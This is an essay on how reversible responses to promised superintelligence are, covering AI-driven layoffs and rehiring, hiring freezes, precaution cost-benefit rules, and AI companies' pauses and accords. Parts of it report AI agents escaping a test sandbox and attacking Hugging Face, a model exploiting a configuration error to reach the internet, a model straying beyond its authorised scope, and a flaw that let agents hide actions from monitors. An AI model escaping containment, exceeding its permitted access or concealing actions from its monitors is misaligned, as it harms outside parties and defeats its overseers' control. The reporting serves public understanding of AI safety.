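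Siemiatkowski attributed the reduction in Klarna's workforce partly to AI and partly to people leaving after a hiring freeze, according to 新浪网's *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%* (2026), so many of the 2,100 lost jobs were not layoffs. IBTimes UK's *The Great AI Layoff Didn't Go As Planned* mentions savings of $10 million. That would be less than $5,000 per lost job, so the figure probably covers only part of what Klarna saved. Recruiting some support staff doesn't mean that Klarna has returned to its old size.

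Ford's reversal shows more clearly that a company may be unable to recover the knowledge it loses when experienced staff leave. In June 2026 Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI quality-control tools performed worse than expected. Some of its most experienced staff had left before Ford could record what they knew, according to HeadTopics' *AI Rebound*. Ford could fill the positions within months, but an engineer who has worked through several generations of cars takes many years to train. Ford still credits AI with part of its improvement in quality, so it has corrected how it uses the technology rather than abandoning it.

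Nobody knows how common such reversals are, as an Associated Press article published in KSL's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* acknowledges. Most of the available figures come from surveys by companies that sell services to employers:

| Who ran the survey | What it sells | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| SHL | Tests for job applicants | Nearly one in five American workers said AI had cost them a job and the employer had asked them back |
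| Orgvue | Workforce-planning software | 32% of organisations that dismissed people because of AI had to rehire |
| Careerminds | Help for laid-off workers | 68% of companies had rehired for at least a quarter of the jobs they cut |
| Gartner | Research and advice | Companies that cut more jobs did not perform better financially |

SHL's result can't be true of the whole country. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so nearly one in five would be around 30 million people. IBTimes UK puts the number of workers who lost their jobs in 2025 as companies turned to AI at just over 100,000. SHL surveyed 1,029 employed Americans online, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), and they may have interpreted the question loosely. People Matters' headline, *Nearly 1 in 5 workers laid off due to AI are asked*, also changes the finding. It applies the fraction to people who lost their jobs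 to AI, while the article applies it to all the workers surveyed.

The Orgvue and Careerminds results also conflict. Orgvue found that only 32 percent of organisations rehired anyone, while Careerminds found that 68 percent rehired for at least a quarter of the jobs they had cut. The two companies may have surveyed different kinds of employer, or Orgvue may have counted only those that felt forced to rehire. Gartner's result doesn't show that job cuts fail to save money, because struggling companies may cut the most. HeadTopics also wrongly claims that nearly 40 percent of the job cuts announced in May 2026 were being reversed. That figure was the share of cuts that employers blamed on AI.

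These surveys establish that some employers cut jobs too soon, but they don't show what share did. Marcus calls the pattern the "Klarna Effect" and treats it as evidence against claims that the singularity has arrived. The pattern is fair evidence about those employers' expectations of AI in 2025 and 2026. But a list of reversals leaves out employers who cut jobs successfully, since they have no reason to announce one.

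Employers may also have to offer better terms to rehire people. Only 6.6 percent of the Americans in SHL's survey said they would never go back to such an employer, but about half would want a significant pay rise and 43 percent would want written guarantees of job security. Someone who has been out of work for six months might accept less than these survey answers suggest. Lucy Beaumont of SHL thinks lost trust is very hard to rebuild. Colleagues who kept their jobs may also start looking for a safer employer, and if they leave, payroll figures would not show the connection to the original cut.

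### Jobs that nobody offered

A hiring freeze harms people who would otherwise have been hired, and who are disproportionately young, though it seems gentler than a layoff because nobody loses a job. These people don't appear in surveys of rehired workers because the company never employed them.

It is hard to tell how much AI has reduced entry-level hiring. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage Marcus quotes, reports that large employers had held back because of economic uncertainty and a belief that AI could take on more work. Other factors may also have contributed, including the sharp rise in interest rates after 2021, technology companies' unusually fast hiring during the pandemic, and some employers' decisions to move junior work abroad. Managers may also prefer to tell investors that AI made new staff unnecessary rather than admit that sales were weak.

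Each explanation for the fall in junior hiring predicts a different pattern. If AI can do junior work, hiring of beginners should fall most in occupations where AI performs well, and should stay low after interest rates come down. If employers merely believe that AI can do the work, the same jobs should disappear at first but return once managers see the results. If high interest rates are the cause, hiring should also fall in jobs that AI barely affects, such as construction. If the cause is pandemic overhiring, the largest gaps should be at companies that grew fastest in 2021. More than one of these causes can operate at once, and employers' beliefs about AI can reduce hiring as much as AI itself can.

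An employer with the budget can reverse a hiring freeze in a few months. But suppose a company that normally hires 20 trainees a year stops for three years. When it starts again, it will have 60 fewer people gaining experience, and seven years later it will have almost nobody it trained itself who has seven to ten years of experience. It can recruit such people from rivals, unless they froze hiring too.

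The young people have fewer ways to recover. Those who graduate into a weak job market tend to earn less for years, even once hiring picks up. Some never return to the occupation they trained for.

### Careers and training places

A student who abandons a career because of a prediction makes a similar decision to an employer's, but she has only one working life, while the employer can spread its risk across a hundred roles. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and closed their radiology training in 2016, new applicants would have needed about five years of hospital training after medical school to fill the gap. Hospitals would also have had to find teachers again to reopen the programmes.

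Ignoring a correct prediction is just as hard to undo. A student who does so may spend nine years and a lot of borrowed money training for work that machines then take over, so advice to carry on regardless is no safer in principle than advice to stop. Training that leads to several careers leaves her more choices, even if it prepares her slightly less well for any one of them. She can also take a shorter course first, just as a company might build part of a project before the rest.

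Whole fields can lose alternatives in the same way. Donovan (2025), a science-policy specialist who supports fusion energy, says in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* that promises of easy success deprive difficult engineering of money and skilled people. Governments can restore funding, as Britain did for AI about a decade after cutting it, but by then some researchers have moved to other work and students have chosen other subjects.

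Donovan also argues that if superintelligence fails to arrive, the changes that governments and companies made for its sake will already have happened. He mentions investment in dirty power instead of clean energy, money taken from education, weaker social safety nets and the dismantling of climate monitoring. He gives no figures, and he doesn't show that promises about AI caused these decisions, many of which have other political motives. The changes would also differ greatly in how permanent they are. A later government can restore a benefit within a year or two, but it can't undo the years that a family went without it. It can also replace a climate satellite, but the measurements missed in the meantime are lost.

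The table below ranks these consequences from easiest to hardest to undo. The order is a judgement based on the factors above, because nobody has measured all the consequences on one scale.

| Consequence | How much people can undo | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending plans without signed contracts | Nearly all | Weeks to months | Some planning costs |
| An employer's hiring freeze, if short | Most | Months | Lost time for applicants |
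| Layoffs of staff whom others can replace | Most | Months | Higher pay, lost trust and the workers' lost income |
| Servers and chips | Part, through resale or other uses | Months to sell; about six years to wear out | A loss for owners and lenders, especially if many sell at once |
| Data centres and grid-connected power plants | Part, if someone finds another use | Years | Idle buildings and possibly higher electricity bills |
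| Long leases and purchase contracts | Little without the other party's consent | One to 30 years | A loss that somebody has to bear |
| Lost expertise and missing years of trainees | Part, through new training | Five to ten years or more | Mistakes and shortages in the meantime |
| A career or training place that someone gave up | Sometimes, at a high personal cost | Many years | Lost earnings and a different working life |
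| Carbon emissions and gaps in climate records | Almost none | Centuries, or never | Extra warming and missing data |

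## Is it worse to act too early or too late on such promises?

A government or an AI developer risks preparing for superintelligence that never comes, or being unprepared if it does. The second mistake could be far worse, but the decision to prepare also depends on how likely superintelligence is, what people would have to give up to prepare, and whether the preparations would work. Preparing means taking precautions, such as inspecting AI companies, slowing their work or planning for emergencies. A company that races to build superintelligence first is also acting on the promise, but it adds to the danger if the promise is true.

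| Mistake | Losses people could mostly recover | Permanent losses |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing for superintelligence that doesn't come | Money spent on audits and emergency plans; delayed products | Deaths from diseases that AI would have helped to cure sooner; harm from problems that officials neglected |
| Failing to prepare for superintelligence that does come | Damage from some cyberattacks; lost jobs, if new ones appear | Deaths in a pandemic or other disaster; loss of human control; extinction |

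The first row includes permanent losses that are easy to overlook. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If a slowdown delays a cure by a year, it comes too late for the people who die of the disease during that year, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives.

### The case against preparing for superintelligence

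Governments can deal with only a few problems at once. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued that they were giving too much attention to a speculative problem. The voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with AI companies that year applied only to models more powerful than any that existed. Altman told Congress that the AI licences he proposed were "not for what these models are capable of today", and he brushed off questions about privacy and copyright.

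O'Shaughnessy also feared that belief in imminent superintelligence would lead to harmful policies. Small companies and open-source projects would struggle to compete if they needed a licence before training a model, and the United States might restrict China's access to chips more harshly than the benefits justified. He expected that if officials treated AI as a matter of national security, they would discuss it in bodies such as the G7, where civil-rights groups and poorer countries have little influence.

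Some of his technical doubts look weaker now. He thought companies might run short of training data or be unable to sustain their spending on computing, but spending has since grown enormously and models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before. His point about limited attention doesn't depend on those doubts, but it is also weaker, because present and future dangers overlap more than they did in 2023. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An auditor who checks whether agents can escape again is working on an existing problem that would be much more serious with a superintelligent system.

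In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that people who warned that AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but instead sped it up. He thinks their warnings gave the companies free publicity and convinced officials in Washington that language models were vital to the nation's survival. He suggests that this may partly explain why the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reacted so aggressively when Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

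This is plausible, but Marcus names no investor or official who acted because of a warning. The companies' fast-growing revenue also gave investors a reason to invest, and the government had other reasons to worry about competition with China. Marcus objects mainly to the early dates. He still wants society to work much harder on AI safety, and says that having 10 to 20 years is "not a lot".

The computer scientist Cal Newport is more dismissive of superintelligence yet more willing to intervene. He says in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that OpenAI and Anthropic can't build it and that nobody knows whether it is possible. But he thinks people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way. He compares the test that led to the Hugging Face attack to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving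 cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

Newport concedes that OpenAI may also have wanted a good test result before selling shares to the public. A company with no interest in superintelligence could have run the same test to impress customers, so the attack is better evidence that OpenAI was reckless than that pursuing superintelligence made it reckless. Still, if Newport is right that the pursuit is harmful even when the goal is impossible, governments have a reason to make AI companies test their systems safely, even if superintelligence is a fantasy.

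### The case for acting now

In an essay published in September 2026, Amodei calls for companies to improve their models more slowly. He says AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack also convinced him that more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, between March and September 2027, a group of such agents could take over the internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He says only that this "could" happen.

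His plan has three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei does not think earlier is always better. He says the pause that some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then. He likens it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. This fits the idea of option value, since delay helps only if somebody learns something during it.

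He also wants tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, so that a slowdown would not let Beijing overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. O'Shaughnessy feared measures like these. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes China's Global Times calling the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance, while President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

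Later that month, more than 20 researchers, including Hinton, Pachocki, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, published a paper on what would happen if AI took over AI research. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the research organisation GovAI summarises the paper's reasoning. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI. Once AI systems can do their jobs, a company could run enough copies to equal millions of researchers. This could set off the intelligence explosion that Good imagined, with years of progress in months or less.

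The researchers say that this is far from certain. Bradley Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, lists what they think could prevent it, including a shortage of computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs. Experts at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also disagreed. Some expected automated research to accelerate AI rapidly, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Much of the paper's evidence that automation has begun comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose figures outsiders can't yet check. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, employees of both companies helped write the paper, though in a personal capacity.

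However, the argument for early preparation depends only on governments being too slow to react if an explosion began, not on an explosion being likely. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If a law takes two years to pass and the dangerous period lasts six months, legislators who start when the danger begins will finish 18 months after it ends.

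Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had long expected that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September he said he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Because he had been less worried before, his change of mind is more informative than another warning from someone who was always alarmed. But a "meaningful" risk could be 2 percent or 40 percent.

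### How likely does the danger have to be?

A simple rule says to take a precaution if

p × L > C

where p is the probability of the loss, L is the part of the loss that the precaution would avoid, and C is its cost. If the precaution costs 1 and would avoid a loss of 50, it is worth taking whenever the loss is more than 2 percent likely. A person can therefore think that superintelligence is very unlikely and still be right to prepare for it.

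People can easily misuse the rule by putting in the wrong numbers. If the precaution would prevent only a tenth of the loss, L is 5 and the threshold rises to 20 percent. People must also use the probability of the loss, which is lower than the probability that the technology arrives. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, the experts gave a 9 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If one in five such systems would cause the loss, the chance of the loss is 1.8 percent, just below the original threshold.

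The problem is harder if someone regards extinction as an unlimited loss. Even a tiny probability of it then justifies any finite sacrifice to prevent it, as with enormous promised benefits, so a government can't use the rule to decide whether to slow AI or help the most careful company win the race.

Putting a finite value on extinction helps less than it seems to. Suppose each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, somewhat less than American regulators use to assess safety rules. A precaution that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would still be worth $80 billion. The decision would depend on whether the true reduction was one in a million or zero, and no forecaster has a record of telling the two apart.

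One reply is to start with precautions that people wouldn't much regret if the danger turned out to be imaginary. In his newsletter *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) describes 23 "low-regret" proposals by the think tank IFP for dealing with automated AI research. He thinks they would give governments more options. GovAI's summary also recommends some measures of this kind. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, and governments would write emergency plans and develop the means to shut down dangerous experiments. Most of these measures would be a relatively small burden until someone had to use them.

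Another reply is to commit in advance to an expensive measure, but take it only if specified evidence appears. Suppose the danger is only 1 percent likely. Acting at once would cost 1 to avoid an average loss of 0.5, so it isn't worthwhile. Now suppose a government spends 0.1 on monitoring and acts only if it sees a warning sign, which appears in 80 percent of the dangerous cases and 5 percent of the harmless ones. It would avoid an average loss of

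0.01 × 0.8 × 50 = 0.4

and its average cost would be

0.1 + (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.05) × 1 ≈ 0.16

The same precaution is now worth taking. But if the sign appears in time in only 20 percent of the dangerous cases, the government avoids a loss of 0.1 at a cost of about 0.15. Much of the disagreement about whether to act now is therefore about how much warning there will be. People who expect years of gradual change can rely on triggers, while people who expect an intelligence explosion within months have more reason to act beforehand.

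### Measures that companies and governments have tried

Several recent decisions show how much reversibility varies in practice. The table gives the position in late November 2026.

| Measure | How easily can people reverse it? | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Very easily | OpenAI ended the September pause on 1 October |
| Anthropic's pauses in testing and training | Very easily | They lasted several weeks |
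| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Easily, because OpenAI keeps the model | OpenAI dropped the planned October release |
| Releasing a model's weights | Not at all once others have copies | Companies continue to release them |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Easily, because Anthropic wrote it | Anthropic dropped it in February |
| White House accord | Easily, because it is voluntary | Six companies have signed |

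OpenAI stopped some of its training twice. In August it paused some reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It stopped again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that this pause lasted 11 days. That is about 3 percent of one of the extra years Amodei wants.

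Even this short pause was useful. OpenAI had agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found several unknown flaws. One was in Brotli, a data-compression tool used in popular web software, and its developers have since released corrected versions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That fix helps internet users even if superintelligence never comes. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

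Anthropic stopped its outside hacking evaluations in August and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI can still release a repaired version. But withholding a release protects only against what customers might do with a model, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If he is right, withholding releases will do little about dangers that arise during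 research.

A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, can't take them back. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, copy it and remove its safeguards. If the company delays, it can still publish the weights later. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It released the model about nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

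Delaying the release of a model's weights also has drawbacks, because open weights let outsiders study the model and use it without depending on one company's permission. Another release adds little danger if equally capable weights are already public. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* reports a claim by the Chinese company Xiaomi that MiMo-V2.6-Pro, released in September 2026, scored 46.3 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of model ability. Claude Opus 5.5, whose weights Anthropic keeps private, scored 58. The case for delay is strongest for models much more capable than the best ones with public weights.

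Anthropic had made a commitment triggered by evidence, pledging to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it decided it would no longer pause in that situation if it also lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The rule above explains why such a pledge is hard to keep. A company that pauses alone bears the full burden but avoids little of the loss if its rivals carry on. If they all paused together, each would lose less ground and they could avoid much more of the loss.

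In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) proposes legislation that would include audits and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but thezvi says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

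The White House accord of 29 September is also easy to abandon. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside evaluator and appoint an independent board committee, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies do not have to use the same auditor or testing method.

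On the same day, Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The government had not yet defined the new term, and he gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition.

Companies can abandon most of these measures in a day. That is convenient if superintelligence doesn't come, but if it does, they may abandon the measures when they matter most. A good precaution should be easy to end when evidence shows the danger has passed, but hard to end just because a rival is catching up.

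### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

Marcus fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation", in which people ignore warnings about AGI when it arrives because earlier ones were wrong. He offers only the analogy for AI, but researchers have studied the effect with weather warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, 2015), participants used a computer's advice to decide whether to treat roads against ice. They followed the advice less often if the computer had given many false alarms, but a slightly lower rate of false alarms made no significant difference.

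These results may not carry over to AI. People learn within hours whether a tornado came, and most tornado warnings come from one official source, whereas AI warnings come from many people who disagree, and most have no clear deadline. So far, public attention has not obviously fallen. Alberto thinks concern about AI safety went mainstream in September 2026, after years of warnings, but the Hugging Face attack had happened only two months earlier, so we can't tell how people would have reacted to warnings alone. A better test would be to ask the same people how seriously they take a new warning before and after an earlier one has failed.

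Acting on small probabilities also inevitably produces false alarms. If a government takes a precaution whenever a disaster is at least 2 percent likely, up to 49 in 50 of its precautions will prove unnecessary, even if its estimates are perfect. Any resulting loss of public trust should count against acting, which raises the probability of disaster needed to justify a precaution.

Stating the probability may reduce that loss. LeClerc and Joslyn found that people followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included a probability.
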